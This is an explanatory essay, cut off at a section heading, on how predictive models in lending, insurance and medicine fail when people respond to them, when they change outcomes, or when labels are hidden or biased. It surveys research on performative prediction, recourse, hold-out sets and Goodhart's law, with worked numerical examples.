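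| | Grouped by present accounts | Grouped by original accounts |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 90%, 60% | 90%, 60% |
| 250 people open dummy accounts | 80%, 60% | 90%, 60% |
| 250 people become as reliable as the first group | 90%, 60% | 90%, 75% |

The 2025 paper's sentence therefore summarises Horowitz and Rosenfeld wrongly, although it would be true of original inputs. The paper's own results agree with theirs. König and colleagues prove that acting on a sign of the outcome always changes P(Y | X). In one of their five artificial data sets, the chance of a good outcome at people's new inputs fell by 70 to 100 percentage points after they followed counterfactual explanations or causal recourse. Improvement-focused advice changed this chance in only one of the five data sets, where the individualised version raised it by up to 60 points.

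A lender usually sees only an applicant's present inputs, so if applicants repay less often than earlier applicants with the same inputs, it should treat the fall as possible evidence of gaming. The fall isn't proof, even without a recession, because advice that improves some people can have the same effect, as it did when the rejected job applicants earned degrees.

The lender also needs new outcomes, because old ones can be wrong for people who have changed. Horowitz and Rosenfeld tested this with real spam data and simulated responses. They made one causal input helpful within its usual range and harmful beyond it. A method that assumed outcomes never change would have appeared 91% accurate under that assumption, but its true accuracy was 84%, partly because it had pushed some people past the helpful range.

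### Self-fulfilling predictions

Doctors can change a patient's outcome by acting on a prediction, even if the patient's inputs stay the same. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) calls this "outcome performativity", in which P(Y | X) changes and P(X) doesn't. Its example is a school district that gives extra help to pupils who a model predicts will drop out. The help can change their chance of graduating but not their past grades.

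Suppose a hospital has 100 high-risk and 100 low-risk patients and treats all of them. Sixty of the high-risk patients and 20 of the low-risk ones die. The hospital then starts using a model that correctly identifies the two groups. Doctors either decide that treating high-risk patients is futile and stop, or give these patients extra treatment.

| Doctors' policy | Deaths among 100 high-risk patients | Deaths among 100 low-risk patients | AUROC |
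|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 60 | 20 | 0.71 |
| Withhold treatment from high-risk patients | 80 | 20 | 0.80 |
| Give high-risk patients extra treatment | 40 | 20 | 0.62 |

Withholding treatment kills 20 more patients but raises the model's AUROC. At the start, the patient who dies has a higher risk score than the survivor in 50% of random pairs and the same score in about 42%. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 0.71. After the change, these figures are 64% and 32%, and the AUROC is 0.80. It rises because the doctors have made the groups' outcomes more different.

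*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example from cancer care. To reduce overtreatment, a hospital reserves palliative radiotherapy for the patients a model predicts will live longest. These patients have slow-growing tumours, but fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. The hospital therefore stops treating the patients who would have benefited. They die sooner, as predicted, so the model's AUROC stays high. In the paper's numerical experiments, harmful policies could raise the AUROC by more than 0.1 without extreme treatment effects.

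Retraining can make the problem worse. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. A model gives a patient with severe lung failure and a past stem-cell transplant a 9% chance, so the patient doesn't get ECMO and dies. After the hospital has turned away other similar patients, a retrained model predicts a 0% chance of survival. The hospital then has no data to show whether better ECMO equipment would save such patients.

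### Correct warnings that look false

In the hospital example, extra treatment saves 20 patients but lowers the AUROC to 0.62. If treatment had halved the high-risk death rate again, to 20%, the AUROC would have been 0.5, no better than guessing. A hospital that judged the model by its AUROC would therefore withdraw it when it was most useful.

Balcarcel and colleagues describe the same problem with a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Staff respond with fluids and hydrocortisone. If these work, the patient's blood pressure never drops and the warning counts as a false alarm. The researchers suggest measuring how often clinicians follow the model's recommendations. A fall in accuracy could be a sign of success if they nearly always do, but prevention is a less likely explanation if they rarely do.

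Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that whether a change in AUROC means harm or benefit depends on who received treatment before. In this version of their results, "high-risk" means a high predicted risk of a bad outcome.

| Before the model, doctors treated | With the model, they treat | A higher AUROC means | A lower AUROC means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Only low-risk patients | Harm | Benefit |
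| Everyone | Only high-risk patients | Benefit | Harm |
| No one | Only low-risk patients | Benefit | Harm |
| No one | Only high-risk patients | Harm | Benefit |

Only one group's treatment changes in each row. If the AUROC rises, that group's outcomes have moved further from the other group's, which means they got worse if the group is high-risk and better if it is low-risk.

The table assumes that a single yes-or-no input divides patients into the two groups, that the mix of patients stays the same, and that doctors follow the policies exactly. Real hospitals rarely meet all three conditions. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend the table only for looking back at models that hospitals introduced without a proper evaluation.

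### A model that stays calibrated

Checking calibration would have revealed a change in both versions of the hospital example. The model predicted that 60% of the high-risk patients would die, but 80% died when doctors withheld treatment and 40% died when they gave more.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a more general result under the same assumptions. If a model is calibrated both on the historical data and after deployment, then for each group of patients, either the treatment hasn't changed or the change hasn't affected the predicted outcome. For example, if the model was calibrated at first, 60% of the patients with a score of 60% died. If it is still calibrated, 60% of such patients still die, so any change in how doctors treat them hasn't affected how many die.

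The result can fail when one score covers several kinds of patients. Suppose the high-risk group contains two kinds, with 50 patients in each, and 30 of each kind die under treatment. If doctors then withdraw treatment from both, deaths rise to 40 among the patients who needed it and fall to 20 among those it was harming. The total is still 60, so the model is still calibrated, but the policy caused ten of those deaths. An unrelated improvement in care could similarly hide harm.

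Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that a model calibrated both before and after deployment is no use for treatment decisions. That is too strong if treatment affects anything besides the predicted outcome. For example, a hospital could use a survival model in deciding to stop giving radiotherapy to patients whose survival the treatment doesn't affect. The death rate wouldn't change, so the model could stay calibrated while helping to spare those patients the side effects.

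The theorem is still a reason for hospitals and regulators to be careful about how they monitor models. Van Amsterdam and colleagues say that American and European regulators' guidance on monitoring medical AI focuses on predictive performance. A hospital that expects its model to prevent deaths should also expect the model's calibration to worsen, and should ask why if it doesn't.

### Outcomes that decisions hide

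The hospital in the example could count every death, but a lender never learns whether the applicants it rejects would have repaid. Researchers call outcomes like repayment *selective labels*, because the decision determines whose outcome anyone sees. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail, where a defendant who stays in jail cannot miss the trial or commit another crime outside, so nobody can check a prediction that they would. The paper also cites research in which tests on approved applicants misrepresented how accurate and fair credit models were for all applicants.

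*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes outcomes that exist but are hidden from outcomes that exist only after acceptance. An untested patient either has the disease or doesn't, so a hospital can find out by testing. A rejected loan applicant has no repayment record to find, and the lender can create one only by making the loan.

Retraining on accepted people alone can go badly wrong, even when nobody responds to the model. Valdrighi and colleagues prove this with a small example, which can be told as a story about a lender. All the applicants would repay, but 10% have an input of 1 and 90% have an input of −1. The model multiplies the input by a weight θ between 0 and some maximum, and the lender accepts anyone whose result is at least 0. The predicted chance of repaying is

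1/(1 + e^(−θx))

With data on everyone, training would set θ to 0, which gives every applicant a 50% chance of repaying. That is poor, but it is the best this very simple model can do. If the lender starts with any positive θ, it accepts only the applicants with an input of 1. They all repay, so retraining raises θ to its maximum. If that is 5, the model fits the data the lender can see almost perfectly, but it gives a 0.7% chance of repaying to the other applicants, all of whom would repay.

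A lender can calculate a range for how many applicants would repay, even though it can't observe whether those it rejected would have. In the dummy-account example, before anyone gamed the rule, 450 of the 500 accepted applicants repaid. Anywhere from none to all of the 500 rejected applicants might have repaid, so the total is between 450 and 950. If the lender has good reason to think that between 40% and 80% of the rejected applicants would repay, the range narrows to between 650 and 850, which includes the true total of 750.

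Valdrighi and colleagues use such ranges to train a model against the worst case. They show that the difference between one round of this training and training with complete data depends on the share of people rejected and the width of the ranges. The guarantee therefore depends on how good the ranges are, and a lender that has never accepted a certain kind of applicant may have little basis for narrowing them.

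### Finding the missing outcomes

Four methods can supply evidence that ordinary monitoring lacks.

| Method | What it identifies | Main cost | Ethical limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept a few rejected people at random | Outcomes across the rejected group | Losses on bad loans or weak hires | Acceptance can harm people, for example by leaving them in debt |
| Compare lenient and strict reviewers | Outcomes of people whom only lenient reviewers accept | Low if cases already go to reviewers at random | A person's result depends on which reviewer they get |
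| Handle a group without the model | Outcomes under usual practice and, if the group is random, the model's effect | The group loses any benefit of the model | Patients may miss useful information without having agreed to it |
| Audit the true outcome | Whether the recorded label is right | Tests, interviews or expert review | Tests may be risky or intrusive |

**Random acceptance.** If the lender accepted 50 of its 500 rejected applicants at random, it would expect 30 to repay and 20 to default, a loss of $5,000, or a fifth of its original profit. From that result, it could estimate that about 46% to 74% of all 500 would repay. The lender needs 80% to break even, so this is enough to show that lending to all of them would lose money. Finding a smaller group of good customers among them would take many more loans.

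The lender could save money by choosing more of the applicants who just missed its threshold. It would then have to weight each borrower by the inverse of their chance of selection, so a borrower with a one-in-ten chance would count as ten people and one with a one-in-two chance as two. It would still not see outcomes for anyone with no chance of selection.

**Different reviewers.** *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the fact that decision-makers often apply different standards. Suppose two loan officers are each randomly assigned 100 applicants. The strict officer accepts 50, of whom 45 repay, and the lenient one accepts 70, of whom 59 repay. Since the two groups of applicants are alike, the lenient officer's 20 extra acceptances brought 14 extra repayments. So about 70% of the people whom only the lenient officer would accept would repay.

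This calculation assumes that the lenient officer would accept everyone the strict one would, and that the choice of officer affects repayment only through acceptance. It doesn't cover the 30% whom both would reject. The 2023 paper calls the assumptions needed to measure a classifier's exact accuracy across all applicants overly strong. The method also stops working if a single model replaces the officers, because everyone then faces the same standard.

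One way to monitor a model is to keep a group of patients whose doctors don't see its risk scores. Medical researchers call this a *hold-out set*. In the hospital example, these doctors would go on treating everyone, and about 60% of their high-risk patients would die. If the death rate were 80% among high-risk patients whose doctors did see the scores, the model would be doing harm, and if it were 40%, the model would be doing good.

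Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, focus mainly on retraining. They discuss QRISK3, a British model that predicts the ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke. A high score may lead a doctor to prescribe statins, which reduce the risk. A new model trained on these patients would underestimate the risk for similar people, who might then not be offered statins. Training on a hold-out set avoids this.

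A hospital can't simply check a model on patients who had a score but no treatment, a "natural" hold-out set that *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) warns against. Suppose 100 patients have a high predicted risk of returning to hospital, and 40 would return without a follow-up appointment. Follow-up halves the risk. If clinicians offer it to 80 of the patients at random, only about 24 of the 100 return, so the warnings look less accurate than they were. The 20 patients without follow-up would still return at the correct rate of about 40%. But in practice clinicians are more likely to leave out the healthiest patients, whose rate might be only 20%.

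How the hospital chooses the hold-out set affects both accuracy and ethics. Chislett and colleagues prefer random selection because it gives a representative group, but asking for consent would probably make the group less representative. Selecting whole hospitals or areas at random lets each doctor treat all patients alike, though patients' care then depends on where they live. Volunteers have agreed to go without a score, but they are unlikely to resemble other patients. Even consent may not justify a hold-out set if missing a warning could cause serious harm.

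Without a hold-out set, everyone may suffer, because the model will become less accurate as medicine changes and retraining can't safely correct it. The case for a hold-out set is strongest when a model needs frequent updates and gives each patient only a small benefit. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* concedes that a hospital that can't accept even one patient going without a score will have to use a worse model.

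If the hospital mainly wants to know whether the model helps patients, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that gives only randomly chosen caregivers access to it. The trial compares patients' outcomes, so it doesn't depend on accuracy measures. Balcarcel and colleagues also support such trials but point out that they can take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

**Audits.** Of the four methods, only an audit, such as a review of full medical records, can expose a wrong label by itself. If a lender's label covers only the first six months of a loan, accepting applicants at random will just produce more six-month labels. But an audit can't recover the repayment record of a loan that was never made, so a lender may need to accept some applicants at random and follow them for the full term.

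The sample must include people whom the model scored as low risk. Medical researchers have known since at least the 1980s that a test looks better or worse than it is if doctors order a definitive examination, such as a biopsy, mostly for patients who test positive. They call this *verification bias*. Examining a random sample of patients who test negative would correct it, but a biopsy carries risks and is hard to justify for someone who seems healthy.

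### Randomised data and ordinary records

Other methods can sometimes detect a failing model faster than randomising treatment does. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) simulated a model that predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Clinicians could choose whether to arrange a follow-up appointment. Partway through, the researchers increased some patients' true risk and measured how quickly different methods raised an alarm.

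The simplest method tracked how often the model's positive and negative predictions were right, without adjusting for treatment. It was the fastest to detect a change in the whole population's risk, partly because follow-up had already made the warnings look less accurate, but it was among the slowest in other cases.

Of the methods that accounted for treatment, a check for overconfident predictions in any group of patients performed best. It worked about as well with ordinary records as with randomised treatment. For every method, randomisation helped most when the change affected patients who received follow-up. It slowed detection when the change affected patients who didn't, because randomisation left fewer patients without follow-up and so provided less data on them.

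Without randomisation, analyses of ordinary records must assume that the records contain everything that affects both the clinicians' decisions and the patients' outcomes. If a nurse arranges follow-up because a patient looks frail, and nobody records the frailty, the adjustment will be wrong. Some methods also need every kind of patient to have some chance of receiving each treatment. Feng and colleagues note that this condition is more likely to fail when a model is very accurate. If clinicians always follow the model's advice, the records contain no similar patients whom they treated differently.

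## Choosing a repair

When a model's predictions no longer track outcomes, the right repair depends on what went wrong. Most owners respond by retraining the model on newer data once monitoring reveals the problem. This fixes some failures, but it can't correct a wrong label, and if people are gaming the model, retraining may settle on a version that serves nobody well.

### Retraining

Retraining is the obvious repair when the world has changed for reasons unrelated to the model. After a recession, recent loans show how often each kind of borrower now defaults, and a model fitted to them should work until conditions change again. If the model itself changes the data, each new version changes the data again, so the owner may have to keep retraining.

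*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave this problem its standard mathematical form. Let θ be a model's parameters and D(θ) the data that appear after its owner deploys it. A loss function measures how badly a model does on each case.

- A model θ is *performatively stable* if no other model has a lower average loss on D(θ). Retraining on those data would return the same model.
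- A model θ is *performatively optimal* if its average loss on D(θ) is at least as low as the loss any other model θ′ would have on D(θ′), the data θ′ would itself produce.

Their example of a biased coin works equally well with borrowers. Suppose 70% of one group and 30% of another would default at the ordinary interest rate. The bank charges more to borrowers with a high predicted risk. The extra interest raises the real default rate by two percentage points for every ten points that a prediction is above 50%, and predictions below 50% lower it in the same proportion.

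The bank's first model predicts rates of 70% and 30%, which changes the real rates to 74% and 26%. Retraining on those rates and using the new model changes them to 74.8% and 25.2%. With further retraining, they settle at 75% and 25%, where the model is stable and its predictions exactly match the real rates.

A model that predicted 83% and 17% would have a slightly lower mean squared error than this one (0.183 compared with 0.188). The real rates would then be 77% and 23%, so the predictions would be wrong by almost seven points, but they would also push the outcomes further from 50%, which makes them easier to predict. The bank would reduce its error by causing more defaults in the group it called risky. A bank that cares about repayment as well as accuracy has to include repayment in the loss function.

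Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

Here, changing the model's parameters changes the data by at most ε times as much. A high γ means that the loss curves sharply around its minimum, so one model fits the data clearly better than others. β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change when the data or parameters do. Retraining converges if the model has little effect on the data and small changes in the data barely move the best fit. Each round multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If that ratio is ½, ten rounds remove more than 99.9% of the distance.

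If a model's predictions change the data too strongly, retraining may never produce a stable model. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a navigation system that predicts the fastest route, which then fills with drivers following the prediction. A model retrained on that traffic jam could send everyone to another road, and the next model could send them back.

Even when retraining settles on a model, that model can be the worst one available. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) prove this in *Outside the Echo Chamber* with a one-parameter example. Suppose the loss is θ²/2 − θz, and deploying θ produces data z = 0.75θ. For any fixed z, the best choice is θ = z, so each round of retraining cuts θ by a quarter, and θ approaches 0. But the loss of each model on the data it produces is −θ²/4, which is highest at θ = 0.

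An owner who starts at θ = 1 has a loss of −0.25. Changing to θ = 0.75 appears to reduce the loss to −0.28 on the existing data, but the loss after deployment is −0.14. In this kind of example, retraining converges to the worst model whenever ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β.

The example is artificial, and Perdomo and colleagues also prove that stable and optimal models differ by at most 2Lε/γ, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data. A stable model is therefore nearly optimal if it has little effect on the data. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic argue that L is often large enough to make this bound uninformative.

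An owner can test for stability by fitting a new model to current data and checking whether it does better than the old one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, compare a model that passes this test to someone in an echo chamber, who hears nothing to challenge their beliefs. The lender that retrained after the dummy accounts and declined all 1,000 applicants is an extreme case, since it made no loans that could prove it wrong. To test for optimality, the owner has to estimate how people would respond to other models and what data would result. The cost-aware rules in Kenya relied on an estimate of how people respond.

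### Using only causes as inputs

Dropping inputs that don't affect the outcome can backfire, even when those are the inputs people game. *Causal Strategic Linear Regression* (Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod, 2020) shows why. An owner may want a rule to predict accurately, encourage people to improve, or reveal what causes the outcome, and a single rule may not do all three.

In one example, a car insurer can see whether customers own a car, drive a minivan or have a motorcycle licence, but not how defensively they drive, which also affects their accident costs.

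| Input that earns a discount | Does it predict accidents? | Does the discount make people safer? | Is the input a cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owning a car | Poorly, because existing owners are no safer than others | Yes, because people who buy a new car drive more carefully to protect it | No |
| Driving a minivan | Yes, because many minivan drivers are careful parents, but not for people who buy one to get the discount | No | No |
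| Having a motorcycle licence | Poorly, once people get licences for the discount | No, because learning to ride makes them more reckless | Yes, because riders understand motorcyclists better |

The licence is the only cause the insurer can see, so a rule that used only causes would reward it. In the example's units, the licence improves a driver's safety by 1, but the recklessness that comes with it reduces safety by 2. Buying a new car improves safety by 2. According to the paper's formula, the rule that makes drivers safest rewards car ownership and penalises the licence, with half the weight it gives car ownership.

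The conflict between predicting accurately and rewarding the right changes disappears if the insurer can see every cause, because it can then weight each input by its true effect. Few model owners can see every cause, so a builder who wants to remove inputs that are only signs of the outcome should ask what else people change when they act on the remaining causes.

The insurer could also find out by experiment. Shavit and colleagues propose publishing a different rule to each of several groups of customers and comparing the groups' accident costs. With d visible inputs, this takes d + 1 rules, including one that rewards none of the inputs. The insurer doesn't need a causal graph, because the customers' outcomes already include the effects of anything hidden. But predictions are less accurate during the experiment, and some customers pay higher prices than others only because of the group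 they were placed in. The method suits outcomes that arrive quickly, so Shavit and colleagues consider short-term creditworthiness a good candidate and long-term professional success a poor one.

### Verifying inputs and using harder signals

A classifier's owner can often keep a useful sign by checking that it is genuine. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2025) models a population of lenders, some moderate and some strict, and a population of applicants. In this model, the effect of checking depends on which lenders can do it. Applicants who would repay can spend money to raise their scores or leave them alone. The others can fake a better score cheaply or spend more to improve. Strategies with above-average payoffs spread over time.

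In their main example, Couto and colleagues found that all lenders became strict from every starting point they tried when moderate lenders couldn't detect faking. Good applicants then had to spend money to prove themselves. When moderate lenders could detect every fake, 96% of starting points led to moderate lenders, bad applicants who improved, and good applicants who spent nothing. The researchers concede that perfect detection is a strong assumption.

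Verification also catches only false information. A bank can check a declared salary with an employer, but checking would confirm that a dummy account exists or that a patient has a balloon pump. If an input is true but uninformative, the classifier's owner needs a signal that is harder to produce.

Such signals often take time to build up, which favours established people. Suppose the lender in the dummy-account example decides to count only accounts at least two years old. This excludes all 250 people with dummy accounts, but also 100 of the 500 with genuine ones, perhaps because they are young or have recently moved to the country. If 90% of genuine customers repay, whether their accounts are old or new, the lender makes $20,000. It made no profit after the gaming, so it has good reason to adopt the rule, even though the rule turns away 90 newcomers who would have repaid. First-time freelancers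 face the same problem when employers stop trusting letters and rely on work histories. An owner who adopts a harder signal can reduce the damage by offering newcomers another route, such as a supervised test or a small first loan.

### Keeping the rule secret

Secrecy makes gaming harder because people have to guess what the model rewards, and in Kenya most of their guesses were wrong. It works less well against professionals, who can submit many applications and see which succeed.

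Secrecy also discourages improvement. Shavit and colleagues give the example of an insurance discount for drivers who take a safety course. If the course only attracts people who are already careful, publicising the discount will make attendance a weaker sign of careful driving. But if the course teaches people to drive better, publicising the discount will reduce accidents and save the insurer money. A classifier's owner should therefore have more reason to publish the weights on features that cause the outcome than on features that only indicate it, provided the side effects are harmless.

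Couto and colleagues note that institutions have ethical and legal reasons to be transparent. People who can't see the basis for a decision can't correct it. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) cites an algorithm that the Netherlands began using in 2013 to detect welfare fraud. It wrongly flagged 30,000 parents, often because of incorrect data, and they had no way to challenge the result. The prime minister and his cabinet eventually resigned.

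### Advising rejected applicants

Advice gives rejected people an alternative to guessing, and it can improve outcomes in the population the model serves. In tests by König and colleagues, advice designed to improve outcomes still worked after the model was retrained, while advice designed only to gain acceptance often failed.

Apple offers a programme called Path to Apple Card to some people it rejects for its credit card. *Incentives to Offer Algorithmic Recourse* (Olckers and Walsh, 2026) quotes one applicant who had to pay off a closed card and cut other card debt from over $4,000 to under $670 in four months. Apple reported in January 2024 that more than 200,000 people had received the card after completing the programme. Paying down debt could plausibly make someone a better borrower, but these figures don't show how many of these cardholders later repaid what they owed.

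In July 2026, Avasarala and colleagues studied what happens over many rounds if everyone follows the advice they are given and the lender then retrains its classifier. They used a simulated loan dataset with seven inputs, as well as records of 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan. A causal graph determined how each action affected a person's other inputs and true score.

Full retraining settled within a few rounds on the Taiwan data, however easy the researchers made it for people to change. On the simulated loans, it settled only when change was hard. Adjusting the model by one small step per round made steady progress on both datasets. The final models predicted better than one fitted only to the original data, and the advantage grew as change became easier. They also stayed close to the best models the researchers could find by searching.

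These results describe simulated outcomes, even for the Taiwan data. The original records show whether each client defaulted, but the researchers replaced this with a probability from another model and calculated how it would change if clients followed the advice. They also assumed that the causal graph was correct. The advice maximised each person's predicted score minus a penalty for acting, so it could still recommend gaming if the model gave weight to a sign of repayment rather than a cause. The experiments measured prediction error and how much people changed, but not how many gamed the model.

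Olckers and Walsh show that recourse, which advises applicants on how to qualify, can hurt people whom the lender would otherwise have accepted. In their example, the lender gains 1 from a profitable borrower and loses 1.5 from an unprofitable one. Without recourse, it accepts anyone with at least a 60% chance of being profitable. Recourse lets it set a requirement, such as reducing debt, that is harder for unprofitable borrowers to meet and makes any borrower who meets it more valuable. The lender then rejects people below 36.2%, offers recourse to those between 36.2% and 66.1%, and accepts the rest outright. Borrowers between 60% and 66.1% must therefore meet a requirement they would not have faced without recourse.

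Under the example's equations, an applicant with a 50% chance of being profitable sees their probability of getting a loan rise from zero to about 19%. For an applicant with a 62% chance, that probability falls from 100% to about 23%, because most people don't complete the requirement. The lender prefers the requirement because its expected profit from the second applicant rises from 0.05 to 0.13.

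The completion rates are low because the example assumes that following the advice can carry a random extra cost of up to twice the value of the loan. The model also has only one lender, and a competitor that accepted the 62% applicant outright might make the requirement unprofitable. Still, anyone who evaluates recourse only among people who used to be rejected will miss this harm.

Meeting requirements also takes time, and *Towards Realistic Models of Change* warns that advice can worsen inequality for disadvantaged groups if it ignores this. Olckers and Walsh cite research showing that a lender may also withhold advice because other applicants could use it to game the model.

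**Recourse with detection of cheating.** Couto and colleagues also tested a version of their model in which strict lenders tell rejected applicants how to improve and detect anyone who fakes it, while moderate lenders still can't detect faking. From an even starting mix, about 65% of lenders became strict and all the bad applicants improved, but all the good applicants still had to spend money raising their scores.

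If most lenders were moderate and most bad applicants were improving at the start, the populations cycled instead. Faking spread because moderate lenders accepted it, so more lenders became strict, and bad applicants went back to improving. Strict lenders then lost business from good applicants who hadn't raised their scores, so moderate lenders became more common again. Good applicants spent almost nothing in these cycles.

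A third possibility is that lenders tolerate faking. This can last if the share of good applicants exceeds λ/(λ + ρ), where λ is the loss on a bad loan and ρ the gain on a good one. For a lender that loses $400 or gains $100, that share is 80%, its break-even point. In one set of simulations without recourse, making lenders adapt five times faster raised the share of starting points that ended in tolerated faking from 30% to 52%. Couto and colleagues note that earlier research found faster updating safer, and suggest the difference may arise because their model has many lenders. Their results are a reason to test more frequent retraining before relying on it.

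### Replacing the label or dropping prediction

Retraining and advice can't fix a wrong label. Retraining makes the classifier fit that label more closely, and advice tells people how to satisfy it. Replacing the label can help a lot where a better one exists. In one health care algorithm, Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score, and a label that combined health and cost reduced that gap by 84%.

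Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan argue that the problem is often more fundamental. They define *predictive optimization* as using machine learning to predict people's futures and making decisions about them based on those predictions. They identified 47 examples in 387 reports, articles and web pages, and examined eight closely. Four of the eight show how what the owner cares about differs from what the model predicts.

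| System | What the owner cares about | What the model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, used in bail decisions | Risk if released before trial | Rearrest within two years, or failure to appear in court |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Mistreatment of a child | Foster care or several referrals within two years |
| Upstart, used in lending | Creditworthiness | Repayment or future salary |
| Facebook's suicide prediction | Risk of suicide | Whether someone assessed the person as high risk |

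They list seven flaws that they consider hard to fix with better engineering:

- A correct prediction may lead to a bad decision. For example, high bail for a defendant whom a model considers risky can make reoffending more likely.
- The label may not match the real goal.
- The training data may not match the people the model is used on. Some places that use one American pretrial tool have a rate of violent reoffending less than a tenth of the rate in its training data.
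- Many social outcomes are hard to predict at all.
- Adjusting an algorithm may not correct unequal performance between groups.
- Giving people a proper way to challenge decisions uses up the time and money that automation was supposed to save.
- People respond to the rule.

Wang and colleagues conclude that such systems are illegitimate by default and that developers should have to show how they avoid these flaws. In the abstract of the 2024 journal version, they instead write that the flaws cause predictive optimization to "fail on its own terms".

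Their evidence on mismatched labels is much stronger than their evidence that outcomes are hard to predict or that people respond to rules. On prediction, they cite Epic's first sepsis model, but the second version did much better, so part of that failure was fixable. On responses to rules, they cite a proposal to allocate kidneys by how long patients would live after a transplant, which they think would have discouraged patients from looking after their kidneys. But few people are likely to risk kidney failure for a better place on a waiting list.

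Critics of this position can reply that a lender without a model still has to choose among applicants, and that human judgement and simple rules are also proxies. Doctors changed their treatments in response to the heart transplant statuses, which are a simple published rule. Doctors who could overrule the care-management algorithm barely changed the share of Black patients it selected. The people who judged pitches in the ChatGPT experiment would have done better by answering "50%" every time.

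This reply shows that removing a model doesn't necessarily remove the problem, but it doesn't show that the model is better. Subprime defaults rose above the predicted level after lenders had less reason to use loan officers' knowledge of borrowers. A single model also applies the same mistake to everyone, whereas loan officers' standards differ. The model's owner needs to compare it with realistic alternatives on the true outcome, including a lottery or, when it is cheap enough, offering help to everyone. It is reasonable to ask developers for that comparison, since they claim that their systems are accurate, fair and efficient.

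### From diagnosis to repair

An owner can work through the possible causes in this order. Several may apply at once.

1. Compare the recorded label with an independent measure of the outcome. If the label is wrong, replace it. If no better label is available, remove the inputs that make its errors worse, or stop using the model for that decision.
2. Check whether similar people whom the model doesn't affect show the same change. If they do, retrain on data from the new conditions.
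3. If decisions based on the model have changed the outcomes, as when doctors act on a warning, collect data from a hold-out set or a trial before retraining.
4. If staff have stopped checking something the model relied on, restore the check and their incentive to do it. Until then, treat the model's estimates as too optimistic.
5. If applicants have changed their inputs, find out how:
   - If the information is false, verify it.
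   - If it is true but uninformative, reduce its weight or use a harder signal, and give newcomers another way to qualify.
   - If the change improves the outcome, keep the input and tell people about it.
6. Try the repair on a random group first. Measure true outcomes where possible, and include people who now face rejection or an extra requirement. If a simpler method does as well, use that instead.

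## Goodhart's law and specification gaming compared with the classifier cases

An owner can repair a classifier without deciding whether Goodhart's law explains the failure. That question matters more to anyone who wants to apply the lessons elsewhere, such as to training AI systems, because the law covers several mechanisms that need different remedies.

### Four variants of the law

Manheim and Garrabrant say a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. Optimisation here can mean selecting cases with a high proxy value or acting to raise that value.

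In the *regressional* variant, selecting for a high score also selects for luck. Suppose a credit score is an applicant's reliability plus random noise, and the two are normally distributed with equal variance. An applicant who scores ten points above the mean is then expected to be only five points more reliable than average. This happens with any imperfect proxy, even if nobody changes their behavior in response to the rule.

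The *extremal* variant occurs when selecting on a proxy picks cases unlike those in which its relationship to the outcome was found. A lender whose customers have always held between one and five accounts might notice that those with more accounts repay more often. If it then favours people with thirty accounts, some of them may be borrowing from one lender to pay another.

In the *causal* variant, the owner's action breaks the relationship. For example, building enough windmills where a model predicts strong wind will slow the wind. In the *adversarial* variant, somebody with different goals breaks it, as the residents of Hanoi did when they bred rats for the bounty.

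| Case | Variant | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Dummy accounts and AI-written application letters | Adversarial | Applicants raise the proxy for their own ends |
| Balloon pumps for heart patients | Adversarial and causal | Doctors respond to the rule, and a pump may also reduce the risk it is supposed to indicate |
| Subprime loans | Adversarial | Investors paid for loans by score, so lenders stopped collecting other information |
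| Extra treatment after a correct warning | Causal | The hospital's action weakens the link between predicted risk and death |
| Treatment withheld because of a poor prediction | None | The link between predicted risk and death grows stronger |
| Epic's first sepsis model | None | The score partly reflected treatment that doctors had already begun |
| Medical cost as a measure of need | Disputed | The bias existed before anyone used cost to select patients |

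The subprime case fits less neatly than the dummy accounts, because nobody had to inflate a score for its meaning to change. How a case is classified also depends on which proxy is meant. When doctors withhold treatment, the risk score still works as a proxy for death, but the AUROC fails as a proxy for the model's usefulness. That failure is causal Goodhart, since the hospital's own policy produces it.

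### A label that was biased from the start

The main reason not to call the medical cost case Goodhart's law is that optimisation didn't cause the bias. The gap in spending between equally ill Black and White patients already existed, and the relationship between cost and illness didn't collapse when hospitals began to use cost as a proxy.

The opposing argument is that choosing the highest-scoring patients is itself optimisation. Manheim and Garrabrant say that selecting on a metric makes the regressional effect worse when only some of the metric's causes are related to the goal. Medical cost is such a metric because it depends on access to care as well as on illness. A hospital that picks the patients with the highest predicted costs therefore selects partly for good access.

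Both arguments are sound, but one concerns the bias in the label and the other concerns the makeup of the selected group. The bias isn't a Goodhart effect, since it would exist even if no hospital ever selected anyone. The makeup of the group is partly a regressional effect. Researchers who train AI systems have separate terms for a similar distinction. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) uses "reward misspecification" for a proxy that ranks outputs differently from the true objective, and "reward hacking" only for cases where optimising the proxy makes true performance worse.

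The distinction matters in practice because a hospital that blamed Goodhart's law might look for patients gaming the score or keep the rule secret, and neither would correct the label.

### When harder selection stops helping

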